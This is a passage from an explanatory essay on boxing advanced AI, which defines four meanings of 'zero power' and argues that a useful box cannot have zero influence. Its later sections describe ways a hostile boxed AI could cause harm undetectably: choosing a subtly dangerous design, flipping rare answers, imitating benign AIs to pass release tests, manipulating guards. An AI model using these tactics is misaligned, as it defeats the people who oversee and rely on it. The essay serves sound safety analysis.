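# Boxing an advanced AI: what "zero power" can and cannot mean

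## What an AI box is and what it is supposed to prevent

An AI box is a computing environment built to limit how much the AI inside can affect or learn about the outside world. In the simplest version, engineers put the AI on a computer with no network connection and no machinery to control. They leave one narrow channel, usually text on a screen, through which a person asks questions and reads the answers. *AI Boxing (Containment)*, a reference page on the AI safety discussion site AI Alignment Forum, names two challenges for any box: stopping the AI from interacting with the world, and stopping it from persuading its human contact to let it out.

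People want boxes because they doubt that they can give an advanced AI the right goals, or verify that they have. *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (Barrett and Baum, 2016) presents a fault tree, a diagram nuclear engineers use to show which events must combine to cause an accident. The tree models a global catastrophe caused by an AI far more intelligent than humans. The catastrophe happens only if six conditions are all met, including that people fail to make the AI's goals safe and fail to contain it. In this model, a box that successfully contains the AI therefore prevents the catastrophe even if the AI's goals are bad.

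People can also agree more easily on what makes a boxed AI safe than on what goals an AI should have. Stuart Armstrong, in *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, pointed out that libertarians, communists and religious groups would each give an independent AI different values and call the result safe. All of them could accept that a boxed AI is safe if it stays in the box and answers accurately. Armstrong thought boxing was worth having because it removes the physical ways out and leaves room for other precautions, but he did not think it was enough on its own to make a superintelligent AI safe.

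### Terms and notation

An *oracle* is an AI that is only allowed to answer questions. The *reader* is the person or process that receives the answers. A reader can be a program, such as one that checks mathematical proofs and reports only whether they are valid.

A *channel* is any route by which what happens inside the box can change what happens outside, or the reverse. The text line is a designed channel. The computer's power consumption and the delay before each answer are also channels, even if nobody thought about them, and so are the questions, which carry information inwards. Arbital's *Boxed AI*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, defines boxing as severely restricting the *manipulable* channels between the AI and the outside. Every computer gives off heat, for example, but the AI can use that heat to act on the world only if it can vary the heat and the variation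 has some effect.

A *bit* is the amount of information in a choice between two equally likely alternatives. One yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit. Twenty answers carry at most 20 bits, enough to pick out one message from about a million (2^20). If the oracle may also answer "undetermined", as in one of Armstrong's proposals, each answer carries up to about 1.6 bits.

P(W | do(a)) is the probability that the world ends up in state W if somebody makes the AI output a. The "do" comes from the mathematics of causation, where it marks a value that someone sets from outside rather than one that an observer sees. Seeing an output can be evidence that an outcome is more likely, even when making the AI give that output would make the outcome less likely. Suppose one dam in ten is unsound, and engineers ask an oracle that is always right whether a particular dam is. After a "yes", they drain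 the reservoir, which prevents nine failures in ten. An unsound dam that nobody drains always fails, and a sound one never does.

The influence of the oracle's answer on floods can be measured by fixing the answer in advance, for sound and unsound dams alike. With do("no"), nobody drains anything and 10% of the dams fail. With do("yes"), the engineers drain every reservoir and 1% fail, so "yes" lowers the failure rate by nine percentage points. Someone who only keeps records might conclude that "yes" is the dangerous answer, because floods follow 10% of the "yes" answers and none of the "no" answers. If P(W | do(a)) were the same for every answer a that the oracle could give, its choice of answer would make no difference to W.

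A claim in this notation has to specify what *a* covers. If *a* means only the words on the screen, even a perfect result for *a* does not cover the delay or the power consumption.

### Keeping the AI from acting, and keeping it from learning

A box can serve two aims, and a design that serves one well may do nothing for the other. The first aim is to keep the AI from acting on the world. Armstrong saw boxing as essentially restricting the AI's means of influence. His list of restrictions starts with physical measures: a metal cage that blocks radio signals, no limbs or moving parts under the AI's control, and a concrete bunker around the whole setup. It then moves to limits on what the AI can output.

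The second aim is to keep the AI from learning about the world. *Information theoretic boxing of superintelligences*, a post on the forum LessWrong, treats limits on both the AI's inputs and its outputs as tools for boxing. The two aims are connected, since an AI that knows nothing about human psychology will find it hard to exploit that psychology with words.

*Side-channels*, a post by the researcher who writes as davidad, argues that the second aim can be achieved more fully than most people assume. Someone outside a computer can use any physical means to find out what is happening inside, such as an accurate clock, a sensitive microphone or a measurement of magnetic fields. But a program inside has no such instruments if the computer runs it as a pure mathematical function, one whose result depends only on its inputs. Computed correctly, the function gives the same result in every room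 and on every machine, so the result can't contain any information about the room.

Under this argument, the engineers must withhold clocks, networks and sources of randomness, and use memory that corrects its own errors. They must also restrict the inputs to data that would be just as likely in a universe with different physics and different builders. Games of Go that a program plays against itself meet this condition, but text from the web does not. As davidad acknowledged, the argument does not help contain the AI's outputs, because once an output reaches human minds, its effects can spread in ways that are hard to prevent or even notice.

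Armstrong valued limits on input much less. He argued that any question gives something away, and that people cannot calculate how much a superior intelligence would deduce from it. The two disagreed less than it seems, because they had different inputs in mind. A Go position contains nothing about human beings, whereas a question about pension reform reveals a language, a legal system and some of the questioners' worries. Keeping an AI ignorant of the world is therefore realistic if its job is narrow and mathematical, but hardly realistic if its job is to give advice. Training on web text gives a language model information about the world before anyone boxes it, so its builders can at most withhold particular facts, such as who the reader is or whether the current session is a test.

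### Confinement and containment

Writers use "boxing", "confinement" and "containment" loosely, and *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* (2017) explicitly treats them as synonyms. Barrett and Baum drew a useful distinction between the last two. *Confinement* covers measures built into the AI system, meaning the software and the hardware it runs on, including its cameras, screens and robot arms. *Containment* covers those measures plus any taken by the rest of society. A metal box around the computer is confinement, while using a second AI to stop the first from seizing power is containment. They also count efforts to enhance human abilities so that people can keep up as containment.

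Physical barriers and outside intervention need different evidence when someone judges a claim about containment. An engineer can inspect a metal box, but can't tell from it whether a company, a regulator or another AI will step in at the right moment, because that depends on how they act.

Barrett and Baum also set an unusual standard for success, since both of their definitions require only that the AI not gain a "decisive strategic advantage", the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for a lead large enough to allow complete domination of the world. By that standard, an AI that leaked its operators' files or bankrupted a company could still count as confined. They also noted that confinement need not increase safety, since some researchers have argued that connecting an AI to the world could be safer in some circumstances.

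*The AGI Containment Problem* (2016) requires much more of a container. AGI, artificial general intelligence, means an AI with roughly human breadth of ability or better. The paper defines a container as an addition or change to the software the AGI runs on that keeps the AGI from breaking any condition its developers rely on. When a programmer inspects the AGI's internal state, the display must show the real computation, not something the AGI chose to show. Alarms must halt the AGI if it escapes part of its containment. The AGI must never have access that would let it rewrite firmware, the low-level code inside hardware devices. These requirements must hold even if the AGI turns out much more intelligent than anyone expected. No software available in 2016 met all of them, though the paper expresses confidence that engineers could build software that did. Two people who both call a system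 "contained" can therefore disagree about nearly everything it might do.

### From Vinge's prisoner to the sandboxes of 2026

Computer scientists had worried about confining ordinary programs since Butler Lampson named the "confinement problem" in 1973. The argument about confining a superior mind took its familiar shape twenty years later, in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993). Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, was replying to the nanotechnology theorist Eric Drexler, who had proposed surrounding superhuman machines with rules or physical barriers so that people could examine and use their results safely. Vinge asked his audience to imagine being locked in a house, with limited data access to the outside, by masters who think a million times more slowly. He had little doubt that, over years of the prisoner's time, the prisoner could come up with "helpful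 advice" that would incidentally lead to freedom.

Vinge's analogy depends heavily on the ratio of thinking speeds. If a master spends one minute considering an answer, the prisoner has nearly two years to prepare the next. The prisoner must also know something about the masters, and the masters must want the advice and act on it. Vinge offered no proof, but his analogy suggests that acting on the answers could free the prisoner however thick the walls of the house are. He objected to Drexler's other option, rules built into the machine, because rules strict enough to be safe would make it clearly less capable than its unrestricted rivals, and competition would favour the rivals. The same competitive pressure applies to a tight box.

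In 2002 the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky turned the dispute into a role-play by text chat. He played the AI, and a volunteer decided whether to release it. He called the results strictly anecdotal evidence. Others looked for designs in which the answers would be easier to control. LessWrong's *Oracle AI* credits the name "Oracle AI" to Bostrom, who then wrote the standard treatment, *Thinking inside the box* (2012), with Armstrong and Anders Sandberg. *Thinking inside the box* concludes that an AI restricted to answering questions might be safer in general than an unrestricted one, but would still be potentially dangerous. The philosopher David Chalmers had considered in 2010 what a completely leakproof box would be like.

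Most boxes in use in 2026 have a more modest purpose than the ones in these arguments. Developers use these boxes, which they call sandboxes, to train, test and run *agents*, AI systems that carry out tasks in many steps with software tools. A typical sandbox gives the agent files to work on and a way to run programs, often with a filtered connection to selected outside services. An agent that couldn't act on anything would be useless for writing software or finding security flaws, so developers deliberately leave some channels open and try to control what passes through them. The containment failures of 2026 happened in sandboxes of this kind.

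"It runs in a box" can therefore describe anything from a machine in a bunker to an agent with a partial internet connection. Someone who has to judge a claim that a boxed AI has no power can take the following steps, in this order:

1. Establish which "zero" the claim asserts. It may mean that the world is exactly as it would be if nobody had run the AI, or only that some named harm is unlikely.
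2. Set that zero against the job that the box is there to do. If people are going to act on the answers, the answers will have effects.
3. List the channels, including the ones that nobody designed, and find out which of them the builders have closed.
4. Measure how much information the remaining channels can carry, in bits, and work out what a limit of that size rules out.
5. Examine the restrictions on what people may ask, what the AI may answer, and who or what reads it.
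6. Ask whether the AI has anything to gain from misusing the channel that stays open, and whether its training could remove that incentive.
7. Check the evidence: what any proof assumes about the hardware and the reader, who ran the tests and how hard they tried to break the box, and how comparable boxes have held up in practice.

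## Stating the claim: four meanings of "zero power"

The claim that a boxed AI has "zero power" can mean any of four things. In the definitions below, *a* is an output and W is a state of the world, as before, and H is a harm named in advance.

- *Zero effect*: the outside world is just as it would be if nobody had run the AI. P(W | do(run, a)) = P(W | do(not run)) for every a.
- *Zero control*: the outside world does not depend on which output the AI gives. P(W | do(a)) is the same for every a.
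- *Zero steering*: the outputs may matter outside, but the AI cannot tell how, so it cannot aim them. The average of P(W | do(a)) over everything the AI cannot tell about the outside is the same for every a.
- *Bounded harm*: whatever the AI outputs, the named harm stays unlikely. P(H | do(a)) ≤ ε for every a, where ε is a stated limit such as one in a million.

A very small box illustrates how the claims differ. The AI inside prints either 0 or 1. An operator outside sees the symbol and lights a lamp with probability 0.9 after a 1 and 0.1 after a 0. This box does not have zero control, because the two probabilities differ. Whether it has zero steering depends on what the AI knows about the operator, and whether it has bounded harm depends on what the lamp is for.

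### Zero effect: the world with and without the AI

No real machine has zero effect. A computer running an AI gives off heat and uses electricity that someone has to pay for. People who know the AI is running may also change their plans before it answers any questions, for instance by starting a rival project.

Armstrong and Levinstein (2015), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, tried to turn the comparison into something an AI could calculate. They wanted to penalise an AI for changing the world, and they defined the unchanged world as the one in which the AI never successfully turns on. To give that world a definite probability, they imagined sending the start signal along a wire through an unstable gas, which has a tiny chance of blocking it. Letting chance determine whether the AI turns on also makes the comparison fairer. If people decided, they might run the AI mainly in emergencies,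 and the world with the AI on would look worse for reasons unrelated to the AI.

Even then, the two worlds can't match exactly. Running the AI puts some particles in different places, and chaotic processes such as the weather magnify the difference over time. Armstrong and Levinstein gave the example of an AI that makes breakfast for an unpredictable voter on the day of a very close election. The voter eats apricots instead of biscuits and, partly because of that, votes for Alice instead of Bob, and Alice wins. The breakfast changed the result, but Armstrong and Levinstein argued that it should still count as low impact, because many minor events could have swung such a close election.

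They therefore looked for changes that somebody could predict. One of their proposals describes the world with millions or even billions of unrelated variables, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. The penalty is the most that switching on the AI changes the probability of any combination of their values. Running the AI may change the day a storm reaches Dhaka, but if nobody could have predicted that change, the probability of a storm on any given day stays about the same.

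A claim of zero effect is incomplete until it comes with a list of variables and a tolerance. The list can't include the AI's own electricity consumption, because that would show at once whether the AI was on. It can include the whole county's consumption if the AI's share is too small to distinguish from normal variation.

Armstrong and Levinstein also recommended a box, but only to hide from people whether the AI was on, because they relied on the penalty to stop it from acting. Any visible impact would then come from the AI's decisions and not from its existence. This becomes difficult once the AI answers a question. They pointed out that the fact that the AI had done something might get reported and discussed, and might affect economic policy or the future development of AI. An AI that had to avoid all such effects might have to do nothing.

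They got around this by adding a second source of messages. If the AI stays off, another system sends a random message instead, and the test compares worlds in which people received the same message. An AI that passes this test has no effect *except through its message*, which is a much more realistic claim for a box than zero effect. They acknowledged that the message may still be very dangerous, because the test deliberately leaves out its content.

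### Zero control: noninterference

Zero control concerns that content, and computer security has had a precise definition of it since Goguen and Meseguer (1982) defined *noninterference* in *Security Policies and Security Models*. Users in group A do not interfere with users in group B if nothing A's users do affects what B's users see.

Their test applies to a computer that receives commands from many users and shows each of them some output. Group A does not interfere with group B if, for any sequence of commands, B's users would see the same output if all of A's commands were deleted and the computer were run again from the start. In one of their examples, some people can create, change and delete a file. If these people do not interfere with a particular user, nothing they do changes what that user reads from the file. If the file didn't exist at the start, the computer will always report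 to that user that it doesn't exist, even after somebody has created it.

Security engineers have used noninterference to stop secret data from reaching the public and to stop untrusted data from mixing with trusted data, as *A Methodology for Information Flow Experiments* (2014) explains. A box needs the second protection, with the AI as group A and everyone outside as group B. According to SRI, the research institute where Goguen and Meseguer worked, noninterference has been quite successful as a formal basis for military rules on handling information at several levels of secrecy.

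Goguen and Meseguer's computer was deterministic, but the operator in the lamp example responds unpredictably. When chance is involved, the definition compares probabilities. *HyperPCTL* (2018) requires every pattern an observer can see to have the same probability whatever the hidden input was. If the hidden input is the AI's choice of output and the observer sees the outside world, this requirement is zero control.

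The meaning of a claim that a box satisfies noninterference depends on what the model behind it includes. Goguen and Meseguer assumed that the system gives users information only through the output they modelled. They said that users can presumably learn things in other ways, which they did not try to describe. For a box, one such way would be through the delay before each answer.

*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), which deals with programs built around AI agents, uses a weaker version of the definition called *termination-insensitive* noninterference. This version is standard in the field and ignores whether a program ever finishes. For programs that always finish, it is equivalent to the full definition. But an AI that could make its program run for ever could send a signal that the weaker version doesn't count, because a reader can notice that no answer has come.

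The *a* in the definition also has to cover all of the AI's outputs together. Suppose the AI prints two symbols, and the operator lights the lamp if they match. If a tester fixes one symbol and picks the other at random, the lamp lights half the time, whichever symbol is fixed and at whatever value, so each symbol on its own seems to make no difference. But the AI chooses both symbols, so it controls whether the lamp lights every time.

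The same can happen with two AIs. Armstrong and Levinstein imagined aiming a laser at an asteroid, where one AI supplies the horizontal coordinate and another the vertical. Each AI would have a low impact if the other were off, because the laser would miss, but together they would deflect the asteroid. Armstrong and Levinstein meant this as a way to get a useful large effect out of two cautious AIs, but two such AIs could also combine to produce a large effect that nobody wants.

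### What zero control means for goals

Noninterference is defined without reference to goals, but it is closely connected to what an AI could achieve, which is the subject of most worries about AI. The *random-output baseline* is what would happen if somebody replaced the AI's output with one drawn uniformly at random from the permitted outputs. Zero control holds exactly when no output does better than this baseline for any goal about the outside world.

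To prove this, let a goal be any rule g that gives each state W a score. The value of an output is the score it brings on average:

V(a) = Σ_W P(W | do(a)) × g(W)

The baseline's value is the plain average of V(a) over all permitted outputs. If zero control holds, P(W | do(a)) is the same for every a, so V(a) is too. Every V(a) then equals the average, so no output beats the baseline.

If zero control fails, some state W* is more likely after one output than after another. Under a goal that scores 1 if W* happens and 0 if it doesn't, the outputs therefore have different values. The largest value is above the average, so the output with that value beats the baseline, which completes the proof.

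In the lamp example, printing random symbols lights the lamp half the time (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5). An AI that aims to turn the lamp on, and can predict how the operator reacts, prints 1 and succeeds with probability 0.9, which is 0.4 higher than with random printing. If it aimed to keep the lamp off, it would print 0 and gain the same amount.

### Zero control in bits

Capacity gives a second measure of the same lamp. Suppose the AI prints 0 and 1 equally often. The lamp is then on half the time, so someone who doesn't know which symbol the AI printed has one bit of uncertainty about whether it is on. Someone who knows the symbol still has about 0.47 bits of uncertainty, because the operator does the unusual thing one time in ten. The difference, about 0.53 bits per symbol, is the capacity of the lamp channel, because the two symbols work symmetrically and so no other mix of them carries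 more information.

*On Bounding Problems of Quantitative Information Flow* (2011) includes a theorem that a program satisfies noninterference exactly when its capacity is zero. This also holds when chance is involved, because if two outputs lead to different probabilities for what happens outside, an AI can use the difference to send at least a fraction of a bit. Zero capacity, zero gain over the baseline and noninterference are therefore equivalent.

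Close to zero, however, capacity in bits can shrink much faster than the gain. If the operator lit the lamp with probability 0.51 after a 1 and 0.49 after a 0, an informed AI would still gain 0.01 over the baseline, but the capacity would be only about 0.0003 bits. Even with a capacity that small, the AI could shift the chance of whatever the lamp controls by a percentage point.

An AI with zero capacity has no control, but one with a large capacity may still have no control over anything people care about. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) gives an example in which a person has one of four possible goals and three moves to achieve it. In one version, the moves only flip seven switches unrelated to the goals. The capacity is 9 bits, but the person never succeeds. In the other version,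 the moves lead to the goals, and the person always succeeds even though the capacity is only about 3.7 bits.

### Zero "empowerment" and what the AI can see

Some researchers use capacity directly as a measure of an agent's power. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005) wanted a measure that would work equally well for bacteria, chimpanzees and people. In *Empowerment*, they defined an agent's *empowerment* as the capacity of the channel from its actions to its own sensors some time later. Empowerment is zero when the agent has no control over what it senses.

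Zero empowerment, in its original form, is the wrong test for whether a boxed AI has zero power, because it ignores any effect that the agent never perceives. Klyubin and colleagues accepted this. They wrote that a neurosurgeon may notice that a patient can make a particular neuron fire, but if the patient never perceives the result, the patient will never know about that control, and it does not count. A boxed AI that prints symbols and never finds out about the lamp also has zero empowerment, although its symbols largely determine whether the lamp lights. Engineers could reduce an AI's empowerment to zero just by cutting off all feedback, without changing the effects of its answers outside the box.

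The definition of empowerment is easy to fix, because Klyubin and colleagues allowed the sensor reading to be replaced by any function of the variables that the action can affect. If the state of the outside world replaces it, zero empowerment and zero control mean the same thing. Anyone who cites zero empowerment in a safety argument should therefore specify whether the action's effects are measured by the agent's sensor reading or by the state of the outside world.

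### Why another measure of power is not zero for a powerless agent

A different measure of power can be well above zero for an agent whose choices change nothing. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, treated power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. They drew goals at random, each in the form of a reward for every state the world could be in, and asked how well the agent could do on average:

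POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here s is the agent's starting state, and R(s) is the reward for being there, which the formula subtracts because the agent has no control over it. V* is the most total reward the agent can collect from s onwards. The discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less, and E is the average over the randomly drawn goals. The fraction in front turns the total into an average reward per step.

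Suppose that each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. An agent stuck in a terminal state, which it can never leave, collects the same reward forever. That reward is 1/2 on average, so the agent's POWER is 1/2, even though its choices make no difference. An agent that can settle in either of two states will pick the one with the larger reward. The larger of two such random numbers is 2/3 on average, so this agent's POWER is 2/3.

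The trapped agent scores 1/2 because the measure includes what the agent would have received anyway. Subtracting what a random choice earns on average, which is also 1/2, removes that part. The trapped agent then scores 0, and the agent with two options scores 1/6.

Turner and colleagues designed POWER for comparing states, so the lowest score here being 1/2 doesn't matter for that purpose, but it does matter to someone who wants to know whether a particular AI has any influence at all. The result also depends on how the goals are drawn. Turner and colleagues noted that if every goal rewards only the terminal state, that state gets the highest POWER.

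Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, objected to POWER on both grounds. For an AI that only gives advice, Oberman wanted a measure that does not depend on randomly drawn goals, tracks the ability to change outcomes rather than how good the available outcomes already are, and is exactly zero when the AI's messages have no causal effect. Oberman's own measure is how far the AI's messages could move events from the course they would take if the person followed their usual habits without the AI.

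Oberman's measure compares the outcome with what would have happened without advice, so its result can differ from that of the random-output baseline. If an operator leaves the lamp off by default but tosses a coin to set it whenever an answer arrives, the AI has zero control, because 0 and 1 lead to the same coin toss. By Oberman's measure it still has some power, because the lamp would have stayed off without an answer.

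### Zero steering: influence without aim

An AI with zero steering may have a great deal of influence that it can't use. Suppose the AI in the lamp example doesn't know which symbol makes the operator light the lamp, and has no reason to think either more likely. If it prints 1, the lamp lights with probability 0.9 if 1 is the right symbol and 0.1 if it isn't, which averages to 0.5. Printing 0 or a random symbol gives the same average. The capacity is still 0.53 bits, because the operator responds to each symbol exactly as before.

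This kind of ignorance doesn't change the capacity. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues showed this with an interface that, 90% of the time, gives a person whichever of two goals they pursue. They then swapped the connections, so that pursuing either goal could only bring about the other. The person never succeeded, but an observer could learn 0.9 bits about their goal from the outcomes, the same as before. Similarly, if the operator in the lamp example secretly swapped the two symbols, the channel would carry as much information as before, but an AI that relied on the old meanings would light the lamp only 10% of the time, 40 percentage points below the baseline.

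Dobrev (2018), in *AI Should Not Be an Open Source Project*, proposed making a box safe by keeping the AI ignorant of the world outside it. An AI in a virtual world with no input or output cannot influence the outer world "in a targeted manner", Dobrev argued, because it would not know that an outer world exists. People likewise can't tell whether they are living in a simulation. Dobrev concluded that removing the input is enough. Anyone who watches the AI gives it an output anyway, because its behaviour influences the watcher and, through the watcher, the world.

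Dobrev's condition is demanding, because a little information can restore most of an AI's ability to steer the lamp. Suppose the uninformed AI prints 1 and then learns that the lamp came on. It should now be 90% confident that 1 is the symbol that lights the lamp. If it prints 1 again, the lamp lights with probability 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. That is a gain of 0.32 over the baseline, or four-fifths of what a fully informed AI would gain. A claim of zero steering must therefore hold whatever the AI might have learned from its training, the questions or earlier answers.

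Ignorance also does nothing to prevent accidents. Suppose the lamp signals a technician to open a valve, and opening the valve floods a building. An AI might print 1 because it is the right answer in a game it is playing, and so flood the building without knowing that the valve exists.

### Bounded harm: a limit on the worst output

*Quantifying information flow in interactive systems* (2019) observes that noninterference is too strict for many purposes. Researchers have often responded by measuring how much information gets through. A claim of bounded harm instead limits the consequences, allowing the AI to influence the world as long as no output raises the probability of the named harm above ε.

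A claim of bounded harm needs the words "for every a", because an average over outputs can hide a disastrous one. *Good and safe uses of AI Oracles* (2017) models escape by assuming that at least one of the oracle's possible outputs would eventually lead to its release. Suppose an oracle gives 20 yes-or-no answers, and exactly one of the roughly one million possible sequences leads to release. A tester who tried random sequences would measure only the baseline, a release about once in a million attempts, but an AI that knew the right sequence could cause a release every time.

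The claim also has to state the period it covers. If each answer can cause the harm with probability up to 0.001, whatever came before, then 1,000 answers can cause it at least once with probability up to about 63%. Oberman similarly showed that even if the influence of an AI's advice is limited to a small amount at each step, the total loss over a long period can be large. In Oberman's model, people also follow more of the advice the longer they use it, so a limit measured on the first day may no longer hold a year later.

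Finally, the limit applies only to the harm somebody thought to name. An AI that meets a strict limit on the probability of a flood may still have complete control over the company's share price.

### Which claims imply which

The table shows what follows when a box meets one of the four conditions.

| If the box has | Zero effect? | Zero control? | Zero steering? | Bounded harm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
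| Zero effect | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only if the harm was already unlikely enough |
| Zero control | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Zero steering | No | No | Yes | No |
| Bounded harm | No | No | No | Yes |

Zero effect implies zero control because, if every output leaves the world as it would be without the AI, all outputs lead to the same world. Zero control implies zero steering because the AI can't steer toward an outcome if its choice of output doesn't change the outcome. This is true however much the AI knows and however intelligent it is.

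Zero effect doesn't guarantee bounded harm, because the harm may be likely already. If 10% of dams fail anyway, an AI that changes nothing still can't meet a 5% limit on dam failures. A limit on *added* harm avoids this problem by requiring that no output raise the probability of the harm more than ε above what it would be without the AI.

Zero control doesn't guarantee bounded harm either, because an AI can cause harm merely by existing. Suppose news of the AI leads a rival company to rush out an unsafe system with probability 0.2, whatever the AI prints. The AI has no control over this, since its choice of output doesn't change the probability. But the harm still has a probability of 0.2, and it might never have happened if nobody had built the AI.

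Zero control makes the harm much easier to measure. If every output leads to the same probabilities, engineers can replace the AI's output with a fixed dummy message, and their estimate of the probability of the harm will hold for every message the AI could have sent. Engineers can't do this with zero steering alone, because the dummy message may be the harmless 0 in a box where printing 1 opens the valve.

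Conversely, bounded harm implies a limited form of control. If the probability of the harm is never above ε, changing the output can't change that probability by more than ε, so an AI that wants to cause the harm can gain at most ε over the baseline. An AI with any other goal may gain as much as the channel allows.

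## Why a useful box cannot have zero influence

People build a box because they want something from the AI inside it, usually answers. That wish limits which kinds of zero power they can have:

1. An answer is valuable to its reader only if some decision depends on it.
2. If a decision depends on the answer, the outside world does too, because readers and their decisions are part of the outside world.
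3. In a box with zero control, the outside world does not depend on which answer the AI gives.

The answers from a box with zero control are therefore worthless. The same is true of zero effect, which implies zero control.

Decision theory, the study of how to choose under uncertainty, makes this precise. The *value of information* is what a decision maker gains by learning something before choosing. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019) credits this idea to Howard's work in 1966. *Agent Incentives* (2021) formally defines an observation as *material* if hiding it from the decision maker lowers the best result they can achieve.

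Suppose a reader must choose an option d without knowing some fact θ about the world, and u(d, θ) measures how good the result is. Without an answer, the reader can do no better than pick the option with the highest average:

V₀ = max_d E[u(d, θ)]

With the oracle, the reader can choose again after each possible answer a:

V₁ = Σ_a P(a) × max_d E[u(d, θ) | a]

Here P(a) is how often the oracle gives answer a, and the average now takes that answer into account. The answers are worth V₁ − V₀, which is never negative because the reader can always ignore them. If the same option is best after every answer, the reader could have chosen it without asking, so V₁ equals V₀. The answers therefore have positive value only if the reader chooses differently after at least two of them. Replacing one of those two answers with the other then changes what the reader does.

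If a boxed AI has almost no control over the result, its answers are almost worthless. Suppose that changing the answer never changes the result by more than some small amount δ, whatever θ is. An oracle that always gives the same answer leaves its reader no better off than having no oracle. A working oracle can leave the reader at most δ better off than that fixed oracle would, so it is worth at most δ.

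The first premise is slightly too narrow, since a mathematician may want to know whether a conjecture is true without planning to act on the answer. But the answer still changes what someone outside the box knows. The argument covers only the value of the AI's answers, and a box can be useful in other ways. For example, its waste heat could warm a swimming pool whatever the AI prints.

Influence doesn't guarantee value, either. A doctor who picks treatments with a random number generator gives the generator complete control and learns nothing from it.

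This argument does not rule out zero steering or bounded harm. An AI that solves puzzles correctly can be useful even if it does not know that anybody outside will use the solutions.

### One bit and two treatments

Suppose each patient needs one of two treatments, A or B, with equal probability. The right treatment always works and the wrong one never does, so a doctor who guesses cures half of all patients. If a boxed AI names the right treatment 90% of the time, a doctor who follows it cures 90% of patients, so one bit of output per patient raises the cure rate by 40 percentage points.

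A hostile AI with the same knowledge can name the other treatment each time, so the doctor cures only 10% of patients. It does this using only the bit that the doctor wanted from it, without escaping or finding a hidden channel.

A careless test could miss this influence, as with the lamp that lit only when two symbols matched. Half the patients recover whether the tester fixes the answer at "A" for everyone or at "B" for everyone. The AI, however, can usually tell which treatment each patient needs. To detect its control, the tester has to record what each patient needed as well as whether they recovered.

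However intelligent the AI is, the worst it can do with this bit is cause every patient to get the wrong one of the two treatments. The worst case depends on what the doctor is willing to do. Suppose there is also a third treatment, which cures the 1% of patients who need it and kills everyone else. If the doctor will give it whenever the AI recommends it, a hostile AI can kill 99% of the patients. The third possible answer adds only about 0.6 bits to the channel. If the doctor never uses that treatment, the cure rate falls by at most one percentage point, and the AI can no longer kill anyone this way.

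The doctor would soon notice a cure rate of 10%. But a hostile AI might want to harm only one patient in a hundred. If it answers honestly for the other 99 and reverses its answer for that one, the doctor can expect about 89 cures instead of 90. Nobody could detect the difference from the records. The answers would still raise the cure rate by nearly 40 percentage points, so the doctor would have good reason to keep following them.

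### The computer in concrete, and Alice

Chalmers made this argument briefly in 2010. He imagined researchers creating AIs in a virtual world from which nothing could leak, and concluded that a truly leakproof system is "impossible, or at least pointless". An AI must have some effect on people to be useful or even interesting to them, and they must at least be able to observe it. He still recommended starting with virtual worlds, because he thought imperfect confinement was almost certainly safer than giving an AI a body.

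Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make a similar argument in *Can developers just keep the AI in a box?*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They point out that it's easy to stop an AI from affecting the world by burying the computers in a dozen metres of concrete and never letting anyone near them. That AI would be safe, but it couldn't help anyone cure cancer or invent anything.

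In one thought experiment, an AI is allowed to talk to only one person, Alice, who is supposed to use its answers to build technology that no human could have designed. To do this, she will almost certainly have to do many things that she doesn't fully understand. In effect, the AI can then act in the physical world through her.

Alice could be completely immune to persuasion and still build something harmful, if she builds from designs that she can't fully check. People often take this argument as a claim that the AI would manipulate her, but Yudkowsky and Soares say that their point is more general. They do also think that a sufficiently intelligent AI could manipulate even a very suspicious guard.

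Suppose Alice asks the AI for a better battery, and 1,000 different designs would pass every test she can run. One of them catches fire after five years. If Alice picked a design at random, she would have a one in a thousand chance of building the dangerous battery. But if the AI picks and knows which design is dangerous, it can make sure she builds that one. It doesn't need to tell her anything false, and the battery works as promised when she tests it. Better tests would let fewer dangerous designs pass, and if none passed, the AI couldn't start a fire by choosing among the rest.

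Alice's safety therefore depends on how well people can check an AI's work. Yudkowsky was pessimistic about this in *AGI Ruin* (2022), arguing that if people can work out every effect of an AI's plan in advance, the AI must be much weaker than they are in that domain. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano disagreed in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, calling it probably wrong and clearly overconfident to claim that people couldn't verify such plans. He thinks checking is much easier than inventing in nearly every field of research and development. *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* identifies this belief about checking as the main difference between its author's views and Christiano's.

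Christiano's point is strongest where people can test directly for what they want. Alice can measure in an afternoon whether a battery holds more charge, but to rule out every other flaw, she would first need a list of what could go wrong. Similarly, software buyers can quickly see that a program runs, but finding its security holes is much harder, and writing down exactly what it should do can take as much work as writing the program. Most experience of checking research also comes from work by people who weren't trying to hide a flaw, so it is weaker evidence of how well people could check a hostile designer's work.

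### Studying the AI without using its answers

An AI can still influence researchers who study it but never use its answers. Chalmers had this kind of study in mind for his virtual worlds, where people could watch whether the AIs were benign before giving them access to the real world. The study helps with that decision only if some result would change it. Observation is therefore a dangerous channel of influence, because the AI's behaviour determines whether it gets out.

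Suppose half of the AIs a team might build are hostile. Benign ones always pass the team's test, and hostile ones that don't know about the test pass 10% of the time. If the team releases only AIs that pass, about 9% of the released AIs will be hostile, instead of 50%. But if the hostile AIs know about the test and can imitate benign ones, they all pass, and the share goes back to 50%. The test is then useless, although an AI's behaviour still controls whether the team releases it. Yudkowsky warned in *AGI Ruin* that an AI with enough strategic awareness can choose what people see to deceive them, including about how intelligent it is.

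Like the doctor, the team can limit the damage by giving up an option. The team could commit never to release this AI, and use what it learns only to decide which of two safety techniques to work on next. A deceptive AI could still lead the team to choose the wrong technique, but it couldn't get itself released by behaving well.

### Answers that a program can check

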